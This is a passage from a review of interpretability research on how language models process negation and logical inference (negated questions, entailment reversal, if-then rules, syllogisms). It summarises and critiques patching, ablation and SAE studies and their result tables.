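Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens to estimate what the attention outputs contain. The outputs raised the score of "solid" for "not gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for "not near the ocean". The researchers also had another language model search the ten highest-ranked words in each layer from 10 to 18 for words related to "not Y", where Y is the negated concept. It found at least one in over 80% of the prompts. In over 30%, it found words for Y itself among the lowest-ranked words, such as "Europeans" when Y was "Europe". Both counts peaked at layer 14. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models both construct a representation of "not Y" and suppress Y, with construction playing the larger part.

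The two percentages don't measure how much each process contributes to the answer. A prompt counted if just one of ninety words was suitable, and any concept that strongly implies "not Y" qualified under the instructions. In their worked example, "remaining" counts as evidence for "not biodegradable". Running the same search on the affirmative prompts would show how often such words appear without negation. Suppression may also be harder to detect, because the lowest-ranked words in a logit lens are often unreadable.

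In the last step, MLPs in roughly layers 17 to 25 turn the constructed vector into an answer. After the prompt "Here is a list of operating systems that are not open source:", one SAE feature in layer 21 raised the scores of "Windows" and ".exe". Zhou and colleagues inspected 20 prompts by hand and found readable features of this kind for eight of them, so this step has less support than the earlier ones.

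### Late attention that favours the wrong answer

Given these mechanisms, the models do worse on negated prompts than expected. Zhou and colleagues compare the models' accuracy (how often they prefer the right answer) with their sensitivity (how often "not" moves that preference in the right direction). If "frog" leads "dog" by six points without "not" and by one point with it, the model is sensitive to "not" but still prefers the wrong answer.

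The last two columns of the table show the results of applying Attention Sink from a middle or late layer through the final layer.

| Model | Accuracy, affirmative | Accuracy, negated | Sensitivity | Accuracy, negated, without late attention | Attention removed from layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% | 17 of 32 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% | 18 of 32 |
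| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% | 27 of 42 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% | 21 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% | 23 of 28 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% | 28 of 36 |

Removing late attention improved every model, which suggests that heads in those layers promote "frog" because it is associated with "amphibian", regardless of whether the prompt contains "not". Zhou and colleagues call these heads shortcut heads. In Llama, removing attention around layer 17 helped, while removing it much later made little difference.

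The gains are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers picked the best layer for each model using the same prompts. A third of the answers remained wrong, so late attention can't be the only cause of the errors.

OLMo-2 seems to have learned the association between "amphibian" and "frog" first and only partly learned to override it in negated prompts. Its accuracy on these prompts fell sharply early in training, then recovered and levelled off, even though the model was sensitive to "not" from an early stage. A model that was guessing would have stayed near 50%, so this history suggests that the models' accuracy near 50% did not come from guessing.

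### Giving the same answer with and without "not"

"Not an amphibian" excludes a whole group of animals, but many negated questions exclude only one answer. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, study questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", where any city except Madrid is acceptable. They built 105,048 pairs of questions with and without negation, using "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". The questions cover general facts, reasoning and the contents of pictures.

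They looked only at cases where the model had answered the original question correctly. This deals with a problem that Kim, Koo and Lim raise in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*. Earlier tests didn't show whether a wrong reply came from the negation or from the model not knowing the fact.

| Model | Repeated the original answer | Changed answers that were of the right kind |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 71.1% | 87.2% |
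| Gemma 3-4B | 60.9% | 94.3% |
| OLMo 3-7B | 54.0% | 93.4% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 52.6% | 96.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.1% | 96.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% | 95.3% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 37.4% | 97.8% |

The models often repeated their answer when "not" was added, but when they changed it, they nearly always replaced a city with another city or a colour with another colour. Some of the repetitions may be reasonable, because a person asked "What is not the capital of India?" without any context might suspect a typing error and say "New Delhi".

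Two patterns in the errors suggest more than that. On average, the open models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it, although knowing the answer ought to make it easier to avoid. Each model also had favourite replies to negated questions. A model that usually replies "Paris" to negated questions about capitals will be right when asked about Spain but wrong when asked about France. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and question collection, models changed their answers less often when the original answer was also the favourite. The measure itself produces part of this pattern, because Yoon and colleagues identified the favourites from the same replies, and repeating an answer helps to make it a favourite.

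### A shared signal at the last token

Yoon and colleagues next traced how "not" affects the reply, mainly in Gemma 3-12B, which has 48 layers. They used cases in which the model had successfully changed its answer and measured its preference for the new answer:

g = log P(new answer) − log P(original answer).

The reported shift measures how far an intervention moves g back towards its value in the question without "not". A shift of 0% means no effect, and 100% means a complete return.

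Very little information goes directly from "not" to the last token. Patching that path shifted g by 1.3%. Patching the path from "not" to "the capital of", the words that specify the kind of answer needed, shifted g by 15.1% in layers 8 to 11. Patching the paths from those words to the last token had its largest effect, 21.9%, in layers 22 to 25. This resembles the route in Llama-3.1-8B, where information from "not" first moves to the neighbouring concept and the result moves to the last token a little before the middle of the network.

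*How Language Models Compute Negation* found the same order for factual statements in Gemma-3 and Qwen3. Negation first combines with information about the relation, such as "capital of", and reaches the last position in the middle-to-late layers. Later layers then attend less to the subject. The study concludes that no separate mechanism flips the answer at the end. For complete statements, by contrast, the truth directions suggest that the truth value without "not" comes first.

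At the last token, negation changes the residual stream in much the same way whatever the question. In layer 22 of Gemma 3-12B, the change for a single question had an average cosine of 0.85 with the average change, d. Yoon and colleagues call d the negation signal and tested it by subtracting it:

h′ = h − βd.

With β = 1 in layer 24, the share of negated questions that got the original answer rose from 4.6% to 41.8%. Since the same vector works for questions about cities, sports and colours, it can't specify the new answer, so later layers have to compute it.

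The signal has a weaker effect in other models. The same test in layer 24 of Llama 3.1-8B left the share at about 20%, and in Qwen3.5-9B the share rose only from 1% to 12%. Other layers worked better for Llama. The table below comes from a follow-up on factual questions that used a layer chosen for each model and kept the intervention going while the model wrote its reply. In the last column, Yoon and colleagues removed the signal but reset selected later heads and neurons to the values they normally have under negation. (A neuron here is a single hidden unit of an MLP.)

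| Model | Original answer returns without the signal | Original answer returns without the signal, selected components reset |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-12B | 56.6% | 17.4% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 50.4% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 21.3% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 11.1% | 2.6% |

In every model, resetting the components undid much of the damage, and more than resetting random components did, so the signal seems to work partly through them. It is less clear what the signal represents, because the negated questions were also longer and stranger than the originals. Testing questions such as "What is supposedly the capital of Spain?" would show whether d is specific to negation.

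### Weaker retrieval and a default answer

The selected components appear to have three roles. Some heads normally retrieve the original answer and do so less under negation. For example, when the model succeeds on factual questions, the attention of L31H13 (head 13 in layer 31 of Gemma 3-12B) to words such as "Spain" falls from 36% to 9%. Other heads attend more to words like "the capital of", and their outputs favour city names in general. Some MLP neurons favour particular cities.

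Yoon and colleagues tested the components by replacing their values with the ones they have without negation. The middle columns show the change in the natural logarithm of each answer's probability, so +1 means an answer became about 2.7 times as likely.

| Change in Gemma 3-12B | Original answer | New answer | Shift in g towards its value without "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore what L31H13 gets from words such as "Spain" | +0.13 | −0.03 | 0.8% |
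| Restore five heads | +3.44 | −2.34 | 21.4% |
| Restore 256 neurons | +4.05 | −2.47 | 24.7% |
| Restore the heads and the neurons | +4.94 | −4.55 | 35.2% |
| Double the neurons' response to "not" | −8.26 | −1.06 | −28.2% |

Random heads shifted g by 2.1% and random neurons by 0.1%, so the selected groups matter. But L31H13 alone has almost no effect. Its drop in attention illustrates weaker retrieval well but explains hardly any of the change in the answer.

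The evidence for heads that promote a whole category is also mixed. The logit lens suggests that L25H8 promotes city names in general, but removing it made the original answer about 4.3 times as likely and the new one about 40% less likely. Removing a head that only promoted city names should make both answers less likely, so L25H8 seems to suppress the original answer too.

In the last row of the table, doubling the neurons' response made the new answer less likely and the original answer far less likely still. This complicates the description of the neurons, because if they mainly promoted a new answer, doubling their response should make that answer more likely. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of doubling comes mainly from suppression.

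Their evidence that the model relies on a default answer is stronger. The neurons tended to promote the same candidates within a category even when the original answers differed. Distributed alignment search gave a similar result. The researchers found four dimensions that control the kind of answer and, for each kind, four that control which candidate the model ranks highest. Negation left the first four largely unchanged but shifted the candidate dimensions in a similar direction, towards the model's default answer to negated questions, whichever answer had to be excluded.

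This would explain why knowing the original answer doesn't help. Attending less to "Spain" weakens "Madrid", but it also leaves the last token with less of the information it needs to exclude Madrid. The model then usually gives its default answer, which is right unless that is the answer the question rules out. Yoon and colleagues contrast this with accounts of human understanding in which people first recall the original answer and then use it to decide what to rule out.

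### Failures and a training remedy

When a model repeats its answer, the same changes occur but are smaller. L31H13's attention to the subject fell from 38% to 17% in these cases, and from 36% to 9% in successful ones. To test whether stronger changes would help, Yoon and colleagues intervened in two ways on questions where the models always repeated their answers. They removed what five retrieval heads got from the subject, and they doubled the response of 256 neurons.

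| Model | Still repeats, heads changed | Still repeats, neurons changed | Still repeats, both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-12B | 94.9% | 58.6% | 57.6% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 84.2% | 75.8% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 97.2% | 63.7% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.7% | 60.0% | 54.3% |

Intervening on the neurons caused most of the change. Cutting off retrieval through the chosen heads had little effect, so the original answer must also reach the last token in other ways. These percentages only measure how often the model stopped saying "Madrid", not whether its new answer made sense.

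Yoon and colleagues argue that the correction fails because it is too weak compared with the support for the original answer. They then checked whether the retrieval heads support that answer more strongly in failed cases. The heads supported it less in Gemma 3-4B, and in the other three models the difference was too small to be sure of. The link between confidence and repetition therefore remains unexplained.

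They also used the diagnosis to design a training method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT). It exaggerates the change that "not" already makes to the model's scores:

target = z + β(z′ − z),

where z holds the scores without "not" and z′ the scores with it. The method picks the smallest β, from 1 up to a limit of 20, at which some other token beats the original answer by as much as the original answer used to lead. Suppose that "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 7 without "not", and 9 and 8 with it. The original lead is 3. With β = 3, the targets become 7 for "Madrid" and 10 for "Paris", so "Paris" leads by 3. The more confident the original answer, the larger the correction. Training then moves the model towards the target while penalizing changes to its answers without "not".

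Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3-12B on PopQA, a collection of factual questions, and compared ALiT with three standard methods. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to give an answer borrowed from another question of the same type. Unlikelihood training only made the original answer less likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) taught the model to prefer the borrowed answer to the original. Diversity in the table is the share of replies other than the most common one, averaged over the kinds of answer.

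| Training | Changed answer, PopQA | Right kind of answer, PopQA | Diversity, PopQA | Changed answer, other collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 99.7% | 90.9% | 46.9% |
| ALiT | 96.6% | 99.9% | 86.5% | 85.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.8% | 100.0% | 8.0% | 86.5% |
| Unlikelihood | 99.9% | 54.0% | 75.2% | 89.4% |
| DPO | 100.0% | 42.8% | 73.6% | 99.2% |

ALiT is the only method that does well in every column of the table, and it lowered the average score on four general benchmarks from 78.0% to 77.7%. It doesn't seem to remove the model's bias toward its default answer. In a separate breakdown, ALiT raised the rate of changed answers from 53% to 67% when the original answer wasn't the default, but only from 34% to 40% when it was. These figures are hard to reconcile with the much higher overall rates in the table. Supervised fine-tuning made the bias worse, lowering the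 rate of changed answers from 34% to 19% when the original answer was the default.

### Single heads and features for "not"

*Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* looks for individual heads that matter for negation in GPT-2 Small, using 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences. The study points to heads in layers 4 to 6, especially L5H11 and L4H4. It scores each pair by how likely the same target word t is in the two versions:

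score = log P(t after the affirmative text) − log P(t after the negated text).

*Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* treats a positive score as a failure. But if t is the word that makes the affirmative sentence true, such as "France" after "Paris is the capital of", then "not" should make t less likely and the score should be positive. The sentences about capitals had an average score of 2.04, so t was typically 7.7 times less likely after the negated text. The study counts all of these sentences as failures, though GPT-2 may have responded correctly to "not" in many of them.

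The interventions are hard to interpret for the same reason. Switching off the selected heads raised the score on sentences about abilities, such as "can jump" and "cannot jump". Replacing the heads' outputs with those from the affirmative sentence raised it further. If the heads only carried "not" to the end of the text, this replacement should have made the two versions more alike and lowered the score. On a separate collection of natural sentences, switching off the heads lowered the average only from 0.762 to 0.755. The heads influence predictions in the main test, but the results don't show that they process negation.

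In *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, Tariq, Cong and colleagues looked for SAE features in a much larger model, Gemma-2-27B. They used invented words so that the model couldn't rely on world knowledge. A small set of features in layer 10 responded to "no", "never", "fail" and the prefix "un-", and changing them reversed the model's logical judgement. Ablating early features weakened later representations by about 40%. GPT-2 Small did little better than chance on similar tasks, which is another reason not to treat its heads as a general model of negation.

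A feature that responds to both "never" and "un-" detects more than one word, but it could still be responding to a long list of negative expressions without representing what they do. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of SAE features, lists a feature in the same layer of Gemma-2-27B that responds to "not", "never" and "nowhere", and also to "only" when it restricts something. This may not be one of the features that Tariq and colleagues found. Double negatives would be a harder test of whether the features act as an operator. If they do, the model's judgement should reverse once for "unkind" and twice for "not unkind".

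Translation gives the clearest evidence that a single direction can control negation. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* finds a direction by averaging the difference between negated and affirmative sentences, then adds or subtracts it while a model translates. In Qwen3.5-9B, adding the direction negated 98% of English sentences translated into Vietnamese, and subtracting it removed the negation from 93%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 95% and 91%. The direction also affects words other than "not". When Chinese translations contained words such as "unwilling" or "rarely", subtracting the direction reversed the meaning 68% of the time, for instance from "rarely" to "often".

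These are two of the models in which removing Yoon and colleagues' signal had little effect. The translation study made larger changes and applied them at every word of the sentence instead of only at the last token. Translation is also easier in one respect, because the model only has to keep or drop the negation and doesn't have to come up with something that isn't the capital of Spain. The weak results for Llama and Qwen therefore don't mean that these models lack a usable representation of negation.

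### Why ablation can mislead

Switching a component off isn't always neutral. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 for a true statement and 2 for a matching false one. The neutral value is 3, halfway between them, so setting the neuron to 0 makes it look "more false" than it does for the false statement.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure this with a scale:

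λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

Here v is the new value, m is the midpoint, and Δ is the neuron's value for the opposite statement minus its value for the current one. A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint, and −1 gives it the value for the opposite statement. For the true statement in the example, m = 3 and Δ = −2, so setting the neuron's value to 0 is a dose of −3.

Other components can also hide the effect of an ablation. In four models that judged statements true or false, Ahmad and colleagues found one or two neurons that accounted for 53% to 57% of the verdict. They then measured how 81 later directions responded when they varied the dose. Each direction's contribution roughly followed a straight line,

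E = own + γλ,

where "own" is its contribution at a neutral dose. For 52 of the directions, γ was reliably negative. These are counterweights, which push against the main neurons in normal operation. When an ablation removes the main signal, the counterweights stop pushing, so the verdict partly survives and the main neurons look less important than they are. Researchers have often described this as the model repairing itself.

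Ahmad and colleagues' results suggest caution about the experiments on negation, although they didn't study negation themselves. Yoon and colleagues restored components to their values without "not", which occur naturally and are equivalent to a dose of −1. Doubling the response to "not" is equivalent to a dose of +3, well outside the normal range. The dose in Zhou and colleagues' Attention Sink varies from prompt to prompt because it depends on what each head produces from the two remaining positions.

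The shortcut heads could also be counterweights. A head around layer 17 might promote "frog" because of "amphibian", regardless of what earlier layers computed. Or it might counteract the signal from layer 14, as the counterweights counteract a true-or-false verdict. Removing the head would improve accuracy in both cases. Researchers could distinguish them by varying the signal from layer 14 in small steps and checking whether how strongly the head promotes "frog" changes with it.

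### A built meaning or a habitual answer

Zhou et al. and Yoon et al. agree that negation reaches the last token through other words, mostly around the middle of the network, and that the model then suppresses some answers and promotes others. They disagree about whether the promotion comes from a vector built for "not Y", which should depend on Y, or favors a default that stays the same whatever the question excludes.

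Their questions may account for some of the difference. "Gas" and "near the ocean" have natural opposites, "solid" and "inland", which a model could learn as pairs. "Madrid" has no opposite, so a model has to pick from thousands of cities and may default to a habitual answer. The models differ too, since Zhou and colleagues used base models and Yoon and colleagues used versions trained to follow instructions.

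Some answers that seem to be constructed from the negated phrase could instead be defaults. "Dog" is a correct answer for an animal that is not an amphibian, but it may simply be the animal the model predicts most often. Changing the excluded group would help to distinguish the two. For "An animal that is not a mammal is a", a model that constructs the meaning should favour something like "lizard", while one that relies on a default would still favour "dog".

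Zhou and colleagues attribute failures to late heads that promote the wrong answer, and Yoon and colleagues attribute them to a correction that is too weak. Both explanations could apply to the same head. A retrieval head that attends less to the subject when the prompt contains "not", but still enough to promote "Madrid", would fit both. Switching it off would improve accuracy, as with the shortcut heads, and its attention would have fallen too little, as in L31H13. Removing what five such heads get from the subject has only a small effect, which suggests that any such explanation has to involve many heads.

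### Choosing an alternative is not a rule of logic

No rule for "not" determines which city to name instead of Madrid, since "Paris", "Oslo" and even "banana" all name things that aren't the capital of Spain. The formula that Asher and Bhar apply to "The capital of France is not" gives Marseille a higher value than Toulouse only because Marseille was the less likely capital, so it would give "banana" a higher value than either. People expect a city because of how questions work in conversation.

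A rule could help a model check an answer it already has. The assumption that Paris is the capital of Spain contradicts the fact that Madrid is its only capital, so not-introduction gives "Paris is not the capital of Spain". A model that says "Paris" by default reaches the same answer without using that fact or making an assumption. Default answers can often avoid the original answer. After supervised fine-tuning, the model avoided it 97% of the time on PopQA, although on average a single reply made up 92% of its answers of each kind.

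Success on these questions is therefore weak evidence that a model follows a rule of negation. Failure is a little more informative, because a model that answers "Madrid" with and without "not" has contradicted itself, if both replies count as assertions. But the model may understand the negation and only fail to find another word to say. Qwen3-8B kept track of which claims were negated when Doan and colleagues supplied the claims and it didn't have to come up with an alternative. To check this directly, researchers could take the questions on which a model repeats its answer and ask it whether "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" is true. A model that correctly answers "False" can apply the truth function of "not" to that statement, even though it failed to do so when choosing a city.

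## Circuits for drawing conclusions from premises

A model can judge "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" by recalling a fact and reversing its truth value. The answer to "Every dax is blue. Pim is a dax. Is Pim blue?" depends only on the premises, so recalling facts about the world won't help. Tasks like this test the use of inference rules most directly, and researchers have traced how several models process them.

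### Reversing an entailment

"Dog" entails "animal", so "not an animal" entails "not a dog". *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) tests whether BERT handles this reversal. The paper introduces 2,678 pairs of sentences that differ in one noun, such as "The three children are not holding plants" and "The three children are not holding flowers". The model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first.

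After training on a standard collection of inference problems, BERT got 94% of the affirmative pairs right but only 2% of the negated ones, so it nearly always gave the answer that would have been right without "not". Adding a collection with about 18,000 problems with negation in both sentences to the training data barely changed the result. Further training on negated pairs raised the score on negated pairs to 90%, even though the test pairs used nouns that did not appear in this further training.

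The researchers asked whether the retrained model follows a short algorithm:

1. Find out which of the two nouns entails the other.
2. If the sentences contain "not", reverse the direction.
3. Answer according to the result.

This algorithm works like the sign-flip algorithm, except that negation reverses the direction of entailment instead of a truth value. Researchers tested whether BERT uses it by means of interchange interventions, which replace a vector from one example with the corresponding vector from another. For example, the premise "not a tree" entails the hypothesis "not an elm". If a vector in BERT records that the hypothesis's noun entails the premise's noun, then replacing it with the vector from an example with "pug" in the premise and "dog" in the hypothesis, where the premise's noun entails the hypothesis's, should change BERT's answer to "doesn't follow".

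Geiger and colleagues tried 36 locations and chose the most promising one, layer 3 at the changed noun in the second sentence. They ran about seven million swaps there, one for every pairing of examples. They looked for sets of examples within which every swap gave the predicted answer, and found sets of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. If the swaps had random effects, the expected number of such sets with more than 20 examples would be below 0.00000001.

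This is why they say that BERT "partially" embeds the algorithm. The four sets cover at most 9% of the examples, and the largest involves only 13 of the 69 more specific nouns. The true match may cover more examples, because BERT could store the relation in different places for different nouns, or in only part of a vector. BERT may also have learned the reversal separately for several groups of related words, although its success with new nouns is evidence against that.

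Even a complete match would not have been evidence for not-introduction, because the proposed algorithm reverses a stored relation without starting from any assumption. Not-introduction would start from the assumption that the thing is a dog.

### Finding the premise that settles a question

*A Implies B* (Hong, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) studied problems with two rules and three facts. The rules might be "P or Q implies R" and "S implies T", with P and S true and Q false. When asked about R, the model should write a short proof that starts with "P is true" and ends with "R is true". Given a few solved examples, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B got 70% to 86% of the proofs right.

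The analysis concerns the first letter of the proof. To choose "P", a model must find the rule about R, look up P and Q, and pick the true one. Asking about T instead of R changes the correct first letter to "S", so the researchers patched attention heads between the two versions of the prompt.

In Gemma-2-9B, 13 heads restored 94% of the normal lead of "P" over "S" when all the other heads were fixed at their outputs from the other version. The table shows how much of that lead remained after removing one group from the 13. At −100%, "S" leads by as much as "P" normally does.

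| Group of heads | What the heads do | Lead without them |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | Find the rule that ends with the letter in the question | −97% |
| Rule-moving | Carry this information to the end of the prompt | −40% |
| Fact-processing | Attend to the relevant fact | 17% |
| Decision | Attend to the letter that the proof should start with | −111% |

Getting from P to "P or Q" takes or-introduction, and getting from "P or Q" to R takes if-elimination. The circuit finds the fact that both steps depend on, but it could do so without a general rule for "or", by searching the letters in the relevant if-then rule for one marked true. Hong and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B only problems with "or", so these models never had to distinguish it from "and".

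Gemma-2-27B, which had to handle both "and" and "or", has additional heads that attend to these words. Patching these heads between two prompts that differed only in the operator strongly affected the answer. This is good evidence that the operator itself influences which fact the model selects. It doesn't show how the model then gets from the fact to the conclusion, since the proof states the conclusion several words later.

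The researchers also trained three-layer transformers on this task alone. These were almost always right, but they didn't divide the work into separate steps. A linear probe could read part of the answer from their residual stream by the second layer. The large models did little with the rules and facts until they reached the question. Studying a circuit in a small, specially trained model may therefore reveal little about how a general language model does the same task.

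### Working out the value of a formula

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that can be solved with truth tables alone. A typical prompt gives the truth values of P and Q and defines R as "not P or not Q", and the model must give the truth value of R. The formulas illustrate 11 laws of logic, including double negation, but the model never has to infer one formula from another. It can evaluate "not not P" by looking up the truth value of P and reversing it twice.

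The experiments covered two Qwen3 models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Replacing a model's processing of the facts with an average did the most damage in early layers. The same replacement did the most damage in middle layers for the formula and in late layers for the question. This order held even when the formula and the question came before the facts. In the middle layers of the Qwen3 models, the influence on the answer shifted from the words "True" and "False" to the letters they belong to, as if each value had been copied to its letter. The shift was weaker in Llama and negligible in Mistral.

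Some attention heads attend to the earlier truth values. Removing 64 of them from Qwen3-14B reduced the right answer's probability lead over the wrong one by 0.74, while removing 64 heads with no identified role increased it by 0.04. In Mistral, removing heads with no identified role also seriously hurt performance, so the heads' roles are less clear in that model.

Chen and colleagues don't know what the MLPs compute, though one would expect a model to apply "not" and "or" to the truth values there. The study therefore shows how truth values reach a formula but not how the model combines them. It also covers only prompts that a model answered correctly in two versions. For Mistral, these were 35% of the prompts that put the facts first.

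Qwen3-14B correctly answered only 54% of the questions built on "P and not P", although that formula is false whatever P is. Most of these questions had a second step, which may explain some of the errors. But a model that recognized contradictions by their form should easily get the first step right.

### Applying an if-then rule

In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) gave models the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", eight examples and a new number. They separated two parts of applying a conditional, testing whether the condition holds and then selecting the right word.

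To find out which of these a layer represents, the researchers changed whether the condition was true without changing the answer. In the original prompt, the number is above 5 and the answer is "dog". In a second prompt, they swapped "dog" and "cat" in the rule and used a lower number, so the condition is false but the answer is still "dog". They then copied the vector at the last position from the second prompt into the first.

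In layers 20 to 22 of Gemma-3-4B, copying the vector changed the answer to "cat" at least 97% of the time, although "dog" was the right answer to both prompts. These layers therefore carry the truth value of the condition, which the model then applies to the original rule. Copying the vector at layer 23 had no effect, because the vector there already carries the answer word. The researchers found such a stage in three models and six languages, and 17 of the 18 combinations met a criterion they had set in advance. They also found it with other conditions, such as whether a letter is a vowel.

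The study didn't find a reusable component for selecting the word. Distributed alignment search found a direction that switched "dog" and "cat" every time on new prompts but almost never switched "fox" and "owl". In Gemma-3-4B, the direction still switched "dog" and "cat" when the rest of the prompt was in Tamil or Chinese, so it seems to be tied to those two words. The perfect score on "dog" and "cat" alone would have suggested a general mechanism.

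If-elimination has to work for any consequent. On Evans's criterion, a single state should be a common cause of all these inferences, and the condition's truth value is a good candidate for part of that cause. The failure to find the second part is weaker evidence against a rule, because a model could select the word with attention heads that copy whatever follows "output" or "otherwise". The researchers would then find no fixed direction for "choose the first word" where they looked.

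In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) changed the consequent of a rule. They trained GPT-2 Small, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model to answer questions about short sets of facts and rules. In "If Dave is nice then he is happy", they replaced the vector at "happy" with one for "great" and asked whether Dave was great. About half of GPT-2's answers followed the new word when the swap was in the first layer, but only about 5% did by layer 6. The drop shows that later layers no longer depend on the vector at that word. The first-layer result is less informative, because a swap there is almost the same as changing the word in the prompt.

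### Chains of implications

To prove "if A then E" by if-introduction, one assumes A, derives E and discharges the assumption. In *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2025) trained a model on a similar task. The model receives five implications in random order, such as "B → C" and "A → B", and must determine whether another implication, such as "A → E", follows from them. It writes out the chain of implications before giving its answer.

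A model with two layers, one attention head in each and no MLPs learned to do this almost perfectly from 3,072 examples. Its attention patterns suggest the following steps:

1. Copy the first letter of the question, A, to start the chain.
2. Find the implication that begins with A and copy its second letter, B.
3. Start the next implication with B, and repeat.
4. Check whether the last letter of the question, E, is at the end of any implication in the chain.

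The second and third steps rely on induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text, an induction head predicts "B" the next time "A" appears. On average, over 99% of the relevant attention went to the position of the correct implication.

A is not among the premises, and the verdict doesn't depend on whether A is true, so the procedure has something in common with if-introduction. But the same steps would find a route between two stations on a railway map. The task contains no facts, so assuming A looks the same as asserting it, and the model has no assumption to discharge. A better test would add some facts and ask, after the verdict, whether B is true. A model that had only assumed A should answer that B doesn't follow.

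Maltoni and Ferrara inspected the model without intervening on it, so their account of the steps is plausible but not causally tested. They also trained a larger, six-layer model to give the verdict without writing the chain. Even with 150,000 training examples, it memorized them and did little better than guessing on new ones.

### Syllogisms by suppression

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked at how GPT-2 Medium completes "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The right answer is "C", and the study measures whether the model prefers it to "B". The circuit works roughly as follows:

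1. Early heads promote "B", because it came after "A are" the first time.
2. Induction heads register that "B" occurs in both premises.
3. A head in layer 11 lowers the score of "B".
4. Later heads carry "C" to the end of the prompt, where it overtakes "B".

The researchers found these parts by replacing the second "B" with an unused letter, which breaks the argument, and patching activations between the intact and broken versions. Removing the circuit's heads lowered the model's performance, and keeping only those heads restored it fully. The results held when numbers replaced the letters and when "each … is" replaced "all … are".

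Kim and colleagues describe the mechanism as error correction and contrast it with the rules a human expert would apply. Given "All A are B. All C are B", a head that suppresses repeated letters might favour "C" because "B" occurs twice, even though nothing follows about whether all A are C. Every form of argument in the study is valid, so its results don't show whether the model can distinguish valid arguments from invalid ones.

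The circuit was also not sufficient for any syllogism with a negative premise, such as "No B are C". The researchers tested 15 valid forms, ten of which have such a premise, and the model's accuracy on those ten ranged from 4% to 59%. The circuit met all their criteria for four of the five affirmative forms.

### What behavior adds

The circuit studies barely cover the rules that involve a temporary assumption, but behavioral tests include some of them. Hsiao and Dutta (2025), in *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models*, asked 23 models with fewer than 10 billion parameters to write proofs about invented things such as "sterpuses". Each prompt contained solved examples, and each rule had 100 questions. All the models scored above 95% on and-introduction and and-elimination. Or-elimination and proof by contradiction were much harder. GPT-2 Large scored 0% on or-elimination, and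 a 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 22% on proof by contradiction.

The study concludes that proof by contradiction requires about 1.6 billion parameters, but size is clearly not the only factor in its results. One model with 270 million parameters scored 11%. Training on worked proofs raised another model of that size from 3% to 46% but lowered one half as large from 3% to 0%. For or-elimination, the same training helped one model and made three others worse. A correct written proof is also weak evidence that a model has discharged the assumption, because the model could copy the layout of the solved examples without tracking what depends on that assumption.

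Wang and Shi (2025), in *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance*, used everyday sentences and asked only whether a conclusion follows. Their version of modus tollens infers "Jane is watching a show" from "If Jane isn't watching a show, then John is reading a book" and "John isn't reading a book". This is demanding because a natural deduction proof needs both not-introduction and double negation elimination. Disjunctive syllogism, which infers Q from "P or Q" and "not P", needs or-elimination, and modus ponens needs just if-elimination.

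| | Modus ponens | Disjunctive syllogism | Modus tollens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 61% | 52% |
| OpenAI o1 | 100% | 90% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| People | 90% | 69% | 63% |

The Llama figures are the average probability of the right answer, and the other figures are the share of right answers. The models date from 2024. Forms with longer proofs are harder, as expected if the models followed the rules, but these forms also contain more negation, which could produce the same order of difficulty. *Comparing Inferential Strategies of Humans and Large Language Models in Deductive Reasoning* (2024) reports that language models' common errors on propositional logic include misunderstanding negations and failing to recognize everything that follows from a supposition.

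In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a small model on formal derivations before showing it any ordinary text. The derivations used 247 patterns of inference, and the model had to predict the next step of each one. After 100 billion tokens of ordinary text, it averaged 87% on 17 language tasks, compared with 77% for a model trained without the derivations. The logic-trained model's internal vectors also varied along fewer directions, and it still matched the other model with about a third of its weights removed.

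Learning derivations thus has a lasting, useful effect on the model, but these results don't show that it still follows the rules when it reads English. The training also wouldn't have taught the model to discharge temporary assumptions, because every step in a derivation is a premise, an axiom or something that follows from earlier steps. Modus tollens is one of the ready-made patterns, so the model never has to derive it using not-introduction.

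### Which rules the studies test

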